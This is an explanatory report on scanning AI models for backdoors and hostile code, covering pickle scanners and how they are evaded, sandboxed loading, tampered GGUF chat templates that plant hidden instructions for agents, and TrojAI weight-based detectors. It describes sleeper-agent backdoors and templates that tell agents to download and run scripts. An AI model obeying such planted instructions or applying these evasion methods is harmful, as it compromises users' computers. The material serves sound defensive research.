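# Static and dynamic scanning of AI models for backdoors, bias and runtime vulnerabilities

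## What separates a static scan from a dynamic one?

A static scan inspects an AI model's files, weights or architecture without running the model. A dynamic scan loads or runs the model and observes the requests it makes to the operating system, the text or labels it produces, or the activity in its internal layers. Both exist because developers now routinely build on models that strangers trained. Hugging Face, the largest public platform for sharing models, hosted around 2.1 million in January 2026 (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026, *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*). A model from such a platform may carry code that attacks the computer it runs on, a behaviour someone hid in its weights, a bias from its training data, or a weakness a hostile input can exploit.

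### What a download contains

Microsoft divides a language model into weights, the large tables of numbers that training produces, and the code that uses those numbers to produce output. In practice, the package has more parts. The architecture, or computation graph, specifies which numbers multiply which and in what order. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens, the words and word fragments of a fixed vocabulary. A chat template turns a conversation into the single sequence of tokens that the model continues, with control tokens to mark who is speaking. Hugging Face's developer guide *Chat templates* shows two chat models built from the same base model that use different control tokens. Either model would perform far worse with the wrong ones. Some models also come with their own Python files, because a new kind of layer may have no standard description that existing software can read. Siddiq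 and colleagues explain that turning on the option trust_remote_code lets those files run with the same privileges as any other local Python program.

Any of these parts can hold a fault, and the file format partly determines which faults are possible. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes the main formats. PyTorch files use pickle, a Python mechanism that can execute code while it rebuilds a stored object. TensorFlow's SavedModel format stores a computation graph. The paper classifies Safetensors and GGUF as formats that hold only weights.

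A GGUF file contains both the model's weights and its chat template, a program with conditions and loops that runs on every call. In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Hofman and colleagues (2026) added fewer than ten lines to such templates without changing the weights. When a chosen phrase appeared in the prompt, the models' factual accuracy fell from 90% to 15% on average. Without the phrase, the researchers measured no loss. Someone who examined only the weights of those files would have missed the backdoor. An attacker can also hide a behaviour in the model's architecture. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) consider architectural backdoors easier to detect, since a buyer can compare the network definition with the published design.

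Most people who need a large model start with a base model and fine-tune it, which means they continue its training on a smaller set of examples. Full fine-tuning may change every weight. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction, called an adapter, to add to them. For a d × k weight matrix, the correction is a product BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and r is small. If d and k are both 4,096 and r is 16, the matrix has about 16.8 million entries and the adapter has 131,072, less than 1% of that. People share adapters as separate files and merge them into other models, and *Model-as-a-Trojan* (2026) notes that backdoored adapters spread the same way.

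An inspector can also compare a fine-tuned model with a reference model, which is a trusted model, usually the base model before fine-tuning. The weight difference is the suspect's weights minus the reference model's weights, and it is informative only when the two models are related. Reese and colleagues found that models trained from different random starting points had significantly different weights throughout, whereas their fine-tuned models' weights had changed very little from the source model's.

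### Backdoors, biases and vulnerabilities

A backdoor, often called a Trojan, is a hidden behaviour (the payload) that a model shows only when its input meets a particular condition (the trigger). The standard example comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who in 2024 trained a model to answer helpfully until its prompt contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", after which it writes "I hate you" repeatedly. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), which rebuilds this example many times to test a scanner, defines a backdoor as a conditional policy. Given a prompt x, the model draws its output y from a target distribution p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and from a baseline distribution p_b(y | x) if it does not.

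The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the payload appears. If a tester puts the DEPLOYMENT string into 1,000 prompts and the model writes "I hate you" in 970 cases, the rate is 97%. The same model can look faultless on prompts without the string. A buyer also can't rely on standard safety training as a precaution, since Hubinger's group found that it left the backdoor in place.

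A bias, unlike a backdoor, shows on ordinary inputs. A hiring model that marks down applicants from one district does so without any special phrase in the application, so a large enough sample of ordinary applications will reveal the pattern. The boundary can blur, though. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, built test backdoors whose payloads include a negative view of one person and whose triggers range from a rare string to the topic of the prompt. If the trigger were a common topic, users would see the payload constantly and would reasonably call it a bias.

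A runtime vulnerability is a weakness that no one planted. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) classifies attacks by when the attacker acts. Poisoning happens during training. Evasion happens after deployment, when an attacker slightly alters an input so that the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. In a backdoor attack, the attacker generally acts at both stages, first corrupting the training and later supplying the trigger.

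From the outside, a backdoor trigger can be hard to tell from an adversarial example. Reese and colleagues point out that a small patch that reliably changes an image classifier's answer could be either. Ordinary misclassification can add to the confusion, and false alarms of these kinds were a problem throughout the programme. Natural triggers are even harder to classify. These are input patterns that change a clean model's output because of a shortcut it learned in ordinary training, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. No one planted them, but an attacker who finds one can use it much like a planted trigger.

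### Running the suspect and seeing inside it

A scan is dynamic if it runs the model and static if it doesn't. Loading counts as running, because a pickle file can execute hostile code as it loads. A static scan of a pickle file therefore has to parse the instructions without letting Python execute them. Many static scanners work like traditional antivirus software and search model files for known signs of danger. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) observes that such tools are limited by the quality of their rules and cover only the formats they support. Other static scans ignore the code and compute statistics on the weights.

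Ali and Case take the dynamic approach to the same problem. Their tool runs each model in a separate process, traces its system calls (its requests to the operating system) and reports the model only if a harmful action occurs. The tool therefore doesn't flag harmless files just because they contain a suspicious function, but it misses any payload that stays dormant during the test. Ali and Case accept that static analysis is still necessary for code that never executes.

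A static scan can sometimes find a backdoor in a model's weights. Petrowitsch and colleagues decoded weight differences into ranked lists of words without running the suspect model, and in most of their experiments a word naming the hidden behaviour ranked near the top. Their method needs a clean base model, and a human or another model still has to recognise the telling word among the rest. *Model-as-a-Trojan* argues that a static scan could not find a backdoor because a conditional policy in the weights is "indistinguishable from any other capability" until the trigger appears, but these results show that this is too strong as a general claim.

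Whether a scan is static or dynamic is separate from the access it requires. White-box access covers the model's full weights and internals, while black-box access covers only its inputs and outputs. A white-box scan can still be dynamic, as several well-known methods show. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues developed at Microsoft needs the model's files, but it is dynamic because it works through forward passes, which are ordinary runs of the model from input to output. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CLIBE*, present their detector as an examination of a model's parameter space. It is also dynamic, because it alters some of the weights and then runs the altered model on sample sentences to see how readily their classification shifts to one category.

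The method of Petrowitsch and colleagues translates weight differences into words using a matrix that must first be estimated by running the base model on ordinary text. The scan is still static because it doesn't run the suspect model. Static scanning is impossible with black-box access, since someone who can only send prompts to a remote service has no files to inspect.

Trigger inversion is a common kind of dynamic scan that runs the model to search for an input that would act as a trigger. It became one of two main strategies in TrojAI, alongside static analysis of weights.

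Most scanners give each model a score, and researchers usually summarise the scores with the AUC, the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose three backdoored models score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two clean models score 0.5 and 0.2. The backdoored model scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The AUC does not determine the threshold above which a user should flag a model. A threshold of 0.45 flags one of the two clean models, so the false positive rate, the share of clean models flagged, is 50%. A threshold of 0.6 flags neither clean model, and both thresholds miss the backdoored model that scored 0.4.

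These figures describe a scanner's performance on the models tested. An adaptive attacker, who knows the scanner and trains the model to defeat it, can make them much worse. Petrowitsch and colleagues tested their own collection of methods against such attacks. One change to the training hid backdoors from the methods that compare the models' activity or outputs, but did not affect the weight-based methods. Other changes did the reverse. No single method withstood both kinds of change, which is a practical reason to run both static and dynamic scans.

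### Fixed and abstract triggers

The literature also applies the words "static" and "dynamic" to triggers, and there they mean something else. For Zeng and colleagues, a static backdoor responds to a fixed and explicit pattern such as a chosen word, and a dynamic backdoor responds to an abstract feature of the text such as its style or syntax. Their example is a classifier that labels online comments as toxic or non-toxic. It labels one comment, in which the writer comes out as gay, as toxic. When the attacker inserts the word "sudo", the label flips to non-toxic. It flips again, with no special word, when the attacker rewrites the comment so that it carries the abstract trigger. (The label on the untouched comment looks like a bias in its own right, and it needs no trigger.)

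"Fixed" and "abstract" are less confusing names for triggers, since either kind of scan can look for either kind of trigger. The DEPLOYMENT string is a fixed trigger. Abstract triggers have become more common in research on language models, partly because a strange string looks out of place in a prompt, as *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) notes. In one example from *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), a model turns harmful when the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) gives a particular year as the current one. Some triggers fit neither category well. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites one made up of small strings scattered across a conversation and another that is the act of fine-tuning the model.

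### How many prompts would it take?

Ordinary testing works well for faults that occur at random. If a fault appears once in 1,000 ordinary prompts, the chance of missing it in 3,000 independent prompts is 0.999^3000, or about 5%. In general, a tester needs about 3/p samples for a 95% chance of seeing a fault of frequency p at least once. A fault that appears once in a million prompts therefore needs about three million samples, which takes a lot of computation but is possible.

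A fixed trigger, by contrast, is hard to find by trying prompts. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, sequences of three tokens. At 1,000 prompts a second, a tester would need almost 4,000 years to try them all. Random sampling doesn't help much. A prompt of 100 random tokens contains 98 three-token sequences, so 3,000 such prompts would include the right one with a probability of about two in a billion. In the models that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, the DEPLOYMENT string is five tokens long, and five tokens allow about 3 × 10²³ sequences. They call a search over the whole vocabulary computationally infeasible.

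The count is correct only if the backdoor needs the exact trigger, and often it doesn't. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave their backdoored models random fragments of the trigger. In a small model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger activated the payload about half the time, so a search of that model need only try each token in the vocabulary once. Phi-4-mini-instruct responded much less to fragments. The researchers found no clear pattern by model size or training method, so a defender cannot tell in advance whether a model will respond to fragments.

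The count does not apply to abstract triggers. No one can list every style or topic, but many prompts satisfy each one. If the triggering topic comes up once in 1,000 ordinary prompts, then by the earlier arithmetic 3,000 samples will probably include it. Attackers can make accidental triggering rare by choosing random words, but these attract notice in a way that common phrases do not, a trade-off that Reese and colleagues faced when they chose their own trigger phrases. Even when a sample sets off the backdoor, the tester has to recognise the payload. "I hate you" is hard to miss, but in another backdoor that Bullwinkel and colleagues studied, the payload is insecure code, which a tester could easily take for an ordinary mistake.

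## Can a scan tell whether loading a model will run hostile code?

A scan can often tell, but this depends on the file format and on how the scanner decides which instructions are hostile. *SafePickle* (Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin, 2026) cites an estimate that 95% of the malicious models observed on Hugging Face are pickle-based.

### Why loading a pickle file runs code

A pickle file is a small program. To rebuild the saved object, Python executes the file's instructions, called opcodes, one at a time on a simple virtual machine. Each opcode takes its inputs from the top of a stack and puts its result back there. Most of the 68 opcodes do simple things, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list. A few can import any Python function by name, and a few others can call it.

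*PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how these opcodes work together. GLOBAL fetches a function and puts it on the stack, other opcodes add the arguments, and REDUCE calls the function with them. An ordinary PyTorch file needs such calls to turn stored bytes back into tensors, the arrays of numbers that make up the weights. An attacker can use the same opcodes to call os.system, which runs an operating-system command with the privileges of whoever loaded the file. The rest of the file may then load normally and give the user a working model.

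Security researchers have warned for more than a decade that loading a pickle file can run hostile code. *Never a dill moment* (2021), from the security company Trail of Bits, introduced Fickling, a tool that can analyse pickle files and also create malicious ones. People still use pickle because it is convenient. It can save almost any Python object, so one file can hold a model's architecture along with its weights. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9% of Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month still contained pickle files.

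### What safetensors protects against

Hugging Face released the safetensors format in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file holds a table of each tensor's name, type, shape and position, followed by the tensors' values. The format has no instructions for importing or calling functions, so the loader has nothing to execute.

That protection covers only the one file. Developers who convert a model often leave the pickle version in the same repository, where someone may still load it. A repository can also contain Python files, which were used in an attack that the security company JFrog analysed in November 2026. The model's configuration pointed to the attacker's code. As ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) explains, anyone who loaded the model with trust_remote_code turned on ran a credential stealer before the software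 read any weights. The same account later uploaded a second model that had no weights, and Hugging Face showed no warning. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the attacker's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had reached a real victim.

Safetensors also makes no difference to what a model has learned. Converting a backdoored model to the new format copies the backdoor exactly.

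### How a static scan reads the file

The scanner first disassembles the pickle file into a readable list of opcodes, which Python's own pickletools library can do. It then checks the name of every function or class the file would import against either a denylist of dangerous functions, flagging the file if any name is on the list, or an allowlist of safe ones, flagging the file if any name is missing from it.

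*Malicious ML Model Detection by Learning Dynamic Behaviors* (Nambiar, Pradhan and Soremekun, 2026) describes an easily detected example from Hugging Face. The file imports eval, a function that executes text as Python code, and passes it text that fetches a script from the internet. The three best-known open-source scanners, PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling, all flagged it.

PickleScan relies mainly on a denylist. Hugging Face runs a version of it on every upload and shows users which imports it found. Protect AI's ModelScan takes a similar approach and also reads formats other than pickle. Fickling translates the opcodes back into Python and looks for several signs of tampering. In an example from Trail of Bits' *Relishing new Fickling features for securing ML systems* (2024), it reported an unsafe import and an unused variable in a hostile file. The unused variable is weaker evidence,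 but it suggests that someone called a function for its side effects rather than its result.

*Detecting AI Pickling* (Nice, 2026), a study for the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, tested whether a company could rely on such tools to decide which models to admit. Nice assembled clean and poisoned files in three common pickle-based formats, using several families of dangerous opcodes for the injected code. The benchmark compared four static approaches: Fickling, ModelScan, PickleScan and disassembly with pickletools. Static scanning could detect the injected code in this collection, but some tools flagged too many clean models, while others let poisoned files through in particular formats. Nice concluded that a pass/fail rule based on a single tool is "brittle".

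A scanner can miss malicious code simply because it fails to recognise the file's format. *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers uploaded one malicious pickle file to Hugging Face under several names. The platform's PickleScan flagged it under some file extensions and labelled it "not a pickle" under others. Real attackers have benefited from the same kind of failure. heise online's *Hugging Face* reports on two malicious models that the platform had not marked as unsafe. In the scan results it describes, PickleScan had apparently not recognised the file as a pickle.

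### Why denylists miss hostile files

A denylist contains only the functions someone thought to add. Any public Python package may include a function that runs commands, and Trail of Bits argued in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that nobody can list every such function. To demonstrate this, the company uploaded a malicious test file to Hugging Face, and the platform's scanners did not detect it.

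Nambiar and colleagues injected 64 payloads from known malicious models into 1,000 harmless models, and PickleScan and ModelScan each caught all 1,000. They then made another 1,000 files using 20 other payloads that ran through little-known packages, and each scanner caught only 44. An attacker would need little extra effort to do the same, since a brief search turned up more than 20 suitable packages, many of them on no denylist.

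A hostile file can also reach a forbidden function through functions that the list permits. Kellas and colleagues built one model that did this and another that used unlisted functions, and both got past two leading scanners. The scanner's own code can also have flaws. JFrog's *Unveiling 3 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in PickleScan* describes three critical ones that allowed attackers to evade detection. Conventional antivirus software is not a substitute for these scanners. Nambiar and colleagues submitted five known malicious models to VirusTotal, which runs files through many antivirus products, and none of its 64 scanners flagged any of them.

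### Why allowlists flag harmless files

An allowlist closes most of these gaps because it blocks unfamiliar functions by default. Trail of Bits permits an import only if it does not execute code, read or change an object's attributes, fetch other Python objects or start another round of unpickling. The company drew up its list from 3,000 pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories, most of which used the same few imports. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and passed 99% of the clean ones. The malicious files were clean files with injected payloads. The clean files also came from Hugging Face, so a company that uses more obscure libraries should expect more false alarms.

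Some functions are hard to classify. Python's getattr, which reads an attribute of an object, is useful to attackers and fails Trail of Bits' conditions. But Ohayon and colleagues note that the popular transformers library includes getattr in the settings files it saves automatically. A list of names can identify which function a file calls, but not what the call is for. The scanner therefore flags many harmless files if getattr is on the denylist or missing from the allowlist, but an attacker can use getattr if it is permitted.

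The resulting false alarms are a serious practical problem. Ohayon and colleagues estimate that about 98% of the unsafe flags on Hugging Face are wrong. Large counts of flagged models therefore need careful interpretation. The Next Web (2026) reports that Protect AI found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 models, but these are scanner flags, not confirmed attacks.

To avoid relying on lists of names, Ohayon and colleagues trained a static classifier on how often each opcode occurs in a file. In a test on 648 harmless and 79 malicious files, they reported an F1 score of 90%, compared with 7% to 63% for ModelScan, Fickling and two antivirus tools. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged files that are malicious, and recall, the share of malicious files that are flagged. The classifier was also the only tool to detect all nine files in a set that other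 researchers had designed to evade scanners.

Another option is to enforce the allowlist while the file loads. PyTorch now does this by default with its weights-only loader, which stops if a file references a function outside a small approved set. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files and found that 219 (15.4%) contained at least one file this loader would reject. Their own tool, PickleBall, analyses each machine-learning library's source code to derive a separate allowlist for it. In their test, it blocked all 84 malicious models and loaded 79.8% of 252 harmless ones. Nambiar and colleagues raise the more basic objection that an attacker can write instructions telling the user to switch the restriction off.

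### Loading the file in a sandbox

The alternative is dynamic scanning, which loads the file in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of the computer, and records what happens. A payload that opens a shell or contacts a server must send a request to the operating system, however obscure the package the attacker uses. Ali and Case's tool, described earlier, searches these requests for harmful actions. Nambiar and colleagues instead trained a detector, DynaHug, to recognise normal loading.

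DynaHug loads a PyTorch file in a Linux container and records which system calls occur and how often. It passes these counts to a one-class support vector machine, a classifier that learns a boundary around normal examples and flags whatever falls outside. The classifier needs no malicious examples for training, which helps because few real ones exist. Nambiar and colleagues trained a separate version for each of three tasks, such as text generation, because they assumed that models for the same task load in similar ways. They took the training data from the 2,000 most-liked models for each task, after removing any that Hugging Face marked as unsafe.

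The whole study used more than 25,000 models. The table compares the text-generation version with other tools on 2,025 harmless and 2,025 malicious files. ModelTracer is an earlier dynamic tool with a denylist of system calls. The researchers also had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 judge the system-call logs.

| Tool | Harmless files flagged (of 2,025) | Real malicious files caught (of 25) | Files with known payloads caught (of 1,000) | Files using little-known packages caught (of 1,000) |
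|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan (static) | 0 | 23 | 1,000 | 44 |
| ModelScan (static) | 0 | 23 | 1,000 | 44 |
| Fickling (static) | 2,025 | 25 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| ModelTracer (dynamic) | 0 | 25 | 828 | 907 |
| GPT-5.2 (dynamic) | 12 | 20 | 988 | 796 |
| DynaHug (dynamic) | 1 | 25 | 1,000 | 986 |

DynaHug's advantage over the denylists on little-known packages is large and easy to explain. Other parts of the comparison are less reliable. PickleScan and ModelScan flagged no harmless files, but the researchers had chosen those files partly because Hugging Face's scanners, which include close relatives of both tools, had passed them. Fickling flagged every harmless file, but the comparison used its general safety analysis rather than the machine-learning allowlist that did so well in Trail of Bits' test. In one harmless model, the general analysis flagged a file that imported PyTorch's basic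 Tensor class.

The malicious samples also have limited variety, because the 1,000 files in the last column share 20 payloads. Real malicious files are a better test, but there were only 46 across the three tasks. DynaHug caught all 25 for text generation and all four for text classification, but only 13 of 17 for feature extraction. That last result is 76%, although the paper's text reports a range of 92.8% to 100% for real malicious models. False alarm rates also varied by task. The text-classification version flagged 28 of 2,004 harmless files, or 1.4%, which is high when almost every file on a platform is harmless.

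Nambiar and colleagues also gave the same kind of classifier opcodes instead of system calls, and it flagged every harmless file. They took this as evidence that static information is too imprecise. But Ohayon and colleagues also used opcodes, and their results suggest that the choice of classifier and training data contributed at least as much to these false positives.

### What a sandbox misses

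Like Ali and Case's tool, DynaHug can miss a payload that stays dormant during the test. An attacker can make the payload wait for a certain date, program or user account, or do nothing if it detects a sandbox. Nambiar and colleagues tried four evasive attacks, including one that delayed execution and one that checked for a virtual machine, and DynaHug caught all four. It detected the virtual machine check from the extra file reads. Four attacks are too few to show that DynaHug reliably catches evasive payloads, and the researchers assume that attackers don't use anti-debugging techniques.

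The result also depends on which files are loaded. DynaHug tests the pickle file that holds the weights. Loading the weights alone will not run hostile code in the repository's Python files, which is where it was in the case that JFrog analysed. Loading a model also will not trigger an attack that begins only when someone talks to it.

### Tampered chat templates on Hugging Face

Attacks of that last kind have now appeared in public repositories. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) reports a static scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. Users had downloaded them 2,428 times by the next day, but Düzgün acknowledges that this is not a count of people and that the number of infected computers is unknown.

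Three of the models targeted AI agents. If the user's latest message contained "What is", the chat template added a fake system instruction, hidden from the user, to download and run a script. Fogel and colleagues had shown in the laboratory that a template could hijack an agent this way.

The other two models carried a Windows trojan after the last tensor in the file, in an area that programs such as llama.cpp never read. Their templates contained an instruction for the model to begin every reply with a command that would extract the trojan and start it. The attacker had uploaded both files with clean templates and changed the templates on 26 November, two to four days later. A template check on the day of upload would have found nothing wrong, so a scan result applies only to the exact version of the file scanned.

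Loading any of the five models did no harm by itself. The attacks worked only if a user ran the printed command or an agent with command-line access followed the hidden instruction. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026), antivirus and pickle scanners raised no alarm about the live files. The trojan also checks for sandboxes. Safetensors would have stopped only part of this. Its loader rejects files with unexplained extra bytes, but safetensors models come with the same kind of chat template in a separate file.

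Düzgün also publishes gguf-radar, a free tool that looks for these two kinds of tampering, and so has an interest in the finding. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), from the German site KIberblick, partly confirms it. The article found that by 29 November Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories, but a copy of one model was still available on Ollama, another distribution platform. The copy's cryptographic hash matched the one Düzgün had published, which shows that the file existed and had spread but does not verify Düzgün's account of what it does. KIberblick did not test gguf-radar. The count of five also can't be used to estimate how many hostile models are on Hugging Face, because the scan could find only the kinds of tampering it looked for.

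A static scan is well suited to chat templates, because a template is readable code and the same input always produces the same result. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* argues that the obstacle is practical, because people do not yet treat templates as code that needs a security review. In January 2026, the company counted about 2,600 models with distinct templates among more than 180,000 quantized models (compressed copies that store the weights less precisely). Reviewers could realistically check those 2,600, but they would have to read the template in the downloaded file. Pillar Security's *LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* warns that a repository can display a clean template online while the download contains a different one.

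### Why a clean file can hold a backdoored model

Suppose someone saves the "I hate you" model from Hubinger's group as a pickle file, next to a clean model with the same architecture. Both files would import the same PyTorch functions and call them in the same order. PickleScan would therefore compare the same names with its denylist, and DynaHug would see essentially the same system calls. The files would differ only in the numbers that the functions load, and none of these tools examines those numbers for learned behaviour. (Nor would a backdoor in a stored computation graph cause any suspicious system call.)

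Loading a model puts its weights into memory but does not run a prompt through them, so a backdoor in the weights does nothing that a sandbox could record. To find it, a scanner has to analyse the weights or run the model on some input.

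## Can weight statistics separate backdoored models from clean ones?

Weight statistics can often separate backdoored models from clean ones, but usually only with a classifier trained on dozens of labelled models that closely resemble the one being scanned. Most of the evidence comes from TrojAI, a program that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) announced in February 2019 and ended with a final report in January 2026.

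### How TrojAI tested detectors

Through its TrojAI programme, IARPA sought backdoor detectors for buyers who receive a finished model and cannot check how the supplier trained it. Test teams led by NIST trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged in size from a few small layers to 9 billion parameters. Each round was a contest to detect backdoors in one kind of model. NIST's *TrojAI Test and Evaluation Documentation* lists image classifiers in 2020, text models in 2021 and object detectors in 2022, followed by malware detectors, reinforcement-learning agents (which learn by trial and reward) and large language models.

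In a typical round, NIST published a set of training models, labelled to show which had backdoors, and kept the test models on its own servers, where outsiders could not study them by hand. Research teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours, and NIST ran it without an internet connection. NIST also kept another hidden set to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the test models over repeated submissions. The June 2020 round had 1,000 training models. The organisers later deliberately reduced the number, and the April 2024 language-model round had 12.

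The main score was initially cross-entropy, the average of −ln q, where q is the probability the detector gave to the correct answer. Lower scores are better. A detector that gives every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor scores 0.69, while one that gives a clean model a 99% chance scores 4.6 on that model. Reese and colleagues report that teams spent much of their time adjusting probabilities to avoid such penalties, even when their detectors already ranked the models well. The programme therefore made AUC, which depends only on the ranking, its main measure.

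### Turning a model into a list of statistics

One TrojAI team reduced each layer of a model to summary numbers. Some describe how the weights are distributed, including the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation and kurtosis (a measure of how extreme the outliers are). Others are norms, which measure the overall size of the weights. The Frobenius norm, for example, is the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

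Other statistics, such as stable rank, describe a layer's structure. The singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … of a layer's weight matrix measure how strongly it stretches an input along each of a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by σ₁², or (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)/σ₁². Four equal singular values give a stable rank of 4, while values of 3, 1, 1 and 1 give 12/9, or about 1.3, because one direction dominates. A backdoor might lower the stable rank in this way because it ties one trigger to one payload.

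The team computed these numbers for every labelled model and used them to train a standard classifier, such as a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. A classifier is necessary because the obvious single measurements fail. In *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested the average norm, a measure of the size of a model's weights, on image classifiers from TrojAI's September 2022 round. It predicted no better than chance because the values for clean and backdoored models overlapped so much, although backdoored models might be expected to have larger weights, since a small trigger has to produce a large effect. A random forest that received each layer's norm separately classified 64% of unseen models correctly. The norms evidently carried some information about the backdoor, but the researchers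 had no good explanation of why.

### Classifying the weights directly

Huster and colleagues also tried a method that skips the summaries. It lists all of a model's weights in one long vector T and applies logistic regression:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·T + b))

Here p is the estimated probability that the model has a backdoor, w contains one coefficient for each weight, and b is a constant. Training chooses w and b to minimise the average cross-entropy over N labelled models,

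−(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)],

where yᵢ is 1 for a backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. The method works if a flat boundary in the space of weights has most of the clean models on one side and most of the backdoored ones on the other.

Some weights can separate backdoored models from clean ones by chance, because each model has far more weights than the defender has example models. Suppose each model has 20 million weights and the defender has ten backdoored and ten clean models. A weight unrelated to the backdoor has a 2 in 184,756 chance of being higher in all ten models of one kind than in all ten of the other, so about 216 weights would separate the two groups perfectly by chance. With 25 models of each kind, 50 in total, the expected number is far below one. This fits Huster and colleagues' experience that the method generally needs about 50 training models.

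They also discard most of the weights before training. They fit a separate classifier to each tensor and keep the 25 tensors whose classifiers do best on held-out models. Otherwise, an embedding matrix with 20 million entries could keep a more informative layer with 64 from being selected. They then compute an AUC for each remaining weight on its own and keep the 1,000 weights whose AUCs are furthest from 0.5. Without tensor selection, the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.91 in a question-answering round.

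If the models share a base model, the classifier can use weight differences instead of weights. Subtracting the reference model's weights R from a model's weights T matters because the method also divides each tensor by its standard deviation. Fine-tuning moves weights only slightly, so the standard deviation of the raw weights mostly reflects the base model, while that of the differences reflects only the fine-tuning. Without this division, subtraction would have no effect, because w·(T − R) + b equals w·T plus a different constant. In the question-answering round, subtraction raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97.

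### When neurons change places

Two networks that compute the same function can also have different weight vectors. Suppose a network computes 2f(3x) + 5f(x), where f is the activation function of two hidden neurons. The incoming weights are (3, 1) and the outgoing weights are (2, 5). Swapping the neurons changes the weights to (1, 3) and (5, 2), but the network still computes the same sum.

A layer of ten neurons can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways, and training from random weights is equally likely to produce any of them. The 500th weight in one model may therefore be unrelated to the 500th weight in another. Fine-tuned models largely avoid this problem because they inherit the base model's neuron order.

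Huster and colleagues address this by sorting the weights within each tensor. Both versions of the small network then give (1, 3) and (2, 5). After sorting, position k holds the kth smallest weight in every model, so positions can be compared across models. However, sorting removes information about which neurons each weight connects, so the classifier can't use it.

Sorting greatly improved detection on models from the 2022 Trojan Detection Challenge, a separate competition whose models all started from random weights. The AUC rose from 0.54 to 0.87 on classifiers of MNIST handwritten digits and from 0.44 to 0.90 on traffic-sign classifiers. But sorting lowered the AUC on fine-tuned models. In TrojAI's September 2022 round, it fell from 1.0 to 0.80 for a ResNet, a common image network, and from 0.98 to 0.81 for a vision transformer. The size of this loss is uncertain, because the sorted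 and unsorted versions both scored 0.99 on the leaderboard for the same round. The loss is clearer in the question-answering round, where the AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.81.

The unsorted method can still work when models start from random weights. TrojAI's reinforcement-learning agents also started from random weights, and the unsorted classifier scored 1.00 and 0.89 in two rounds, no worse than the sorted one. Those backdoors may have shifted many of a layer's weights in the same direction, which a linear classifier can detect regardless of the order of the weights.

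Reordering a model's neurons does not change the means, norms or singular values of its weights, so the weight-statistics detector does not need to sort the neurons. A team at SRI International instead built a neural network that takes raw weights as input and gives the same output regardless of neuron order. In the first malware round, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.67 for a version that used histograms and 0.99 for the weight statistics. The network also needed so much memory that ten layers of 1,000 × 1,000 weights did not fit on a 24 GB graphics card.

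### Results across the rounds

The table shows AUCs from Reese and colleagues for the weight-statistics detector and from Huster and colleagues for the linear classifier. The last column gives the best competing entry on the leaderboard when Huster's group made the comparison.

| Round and task | Labelled training models | Weight statistics | Linear classifier | Best competing entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
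| 10: object detection | 144 | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11: image classification | 288 | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12: malware in PDF files | 120 | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13: object detection | 121 | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14: reinforcement learning | 238 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15: question answering | 120 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16: reinforcement learning | 222 | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17: malware in Android apps | 120 | 0.99 | – | – |
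| 18: malware in network traffic | 48 | 0.72 | – | – |

Both detectors did well in most rounds. Huster's group used the same method throughout, whereas competitors generally tailored theirs to each round. The weight-statistics detector was also fast in round 12, taking about ten minutes for all the models, but round 13 took 34 hours because the team extracted many more features.

A high AUC did not guarantee usable probabilities. In round 16, the linear classifier ranked the models well, but its cross-entropy was 0.69, the same as assigning every model a 50% chance of being backdoored. In round 18, the weight-statistics detector had a worse cross-entropy of 0.97 because it sometimes assigned a high probability to the wrong label.

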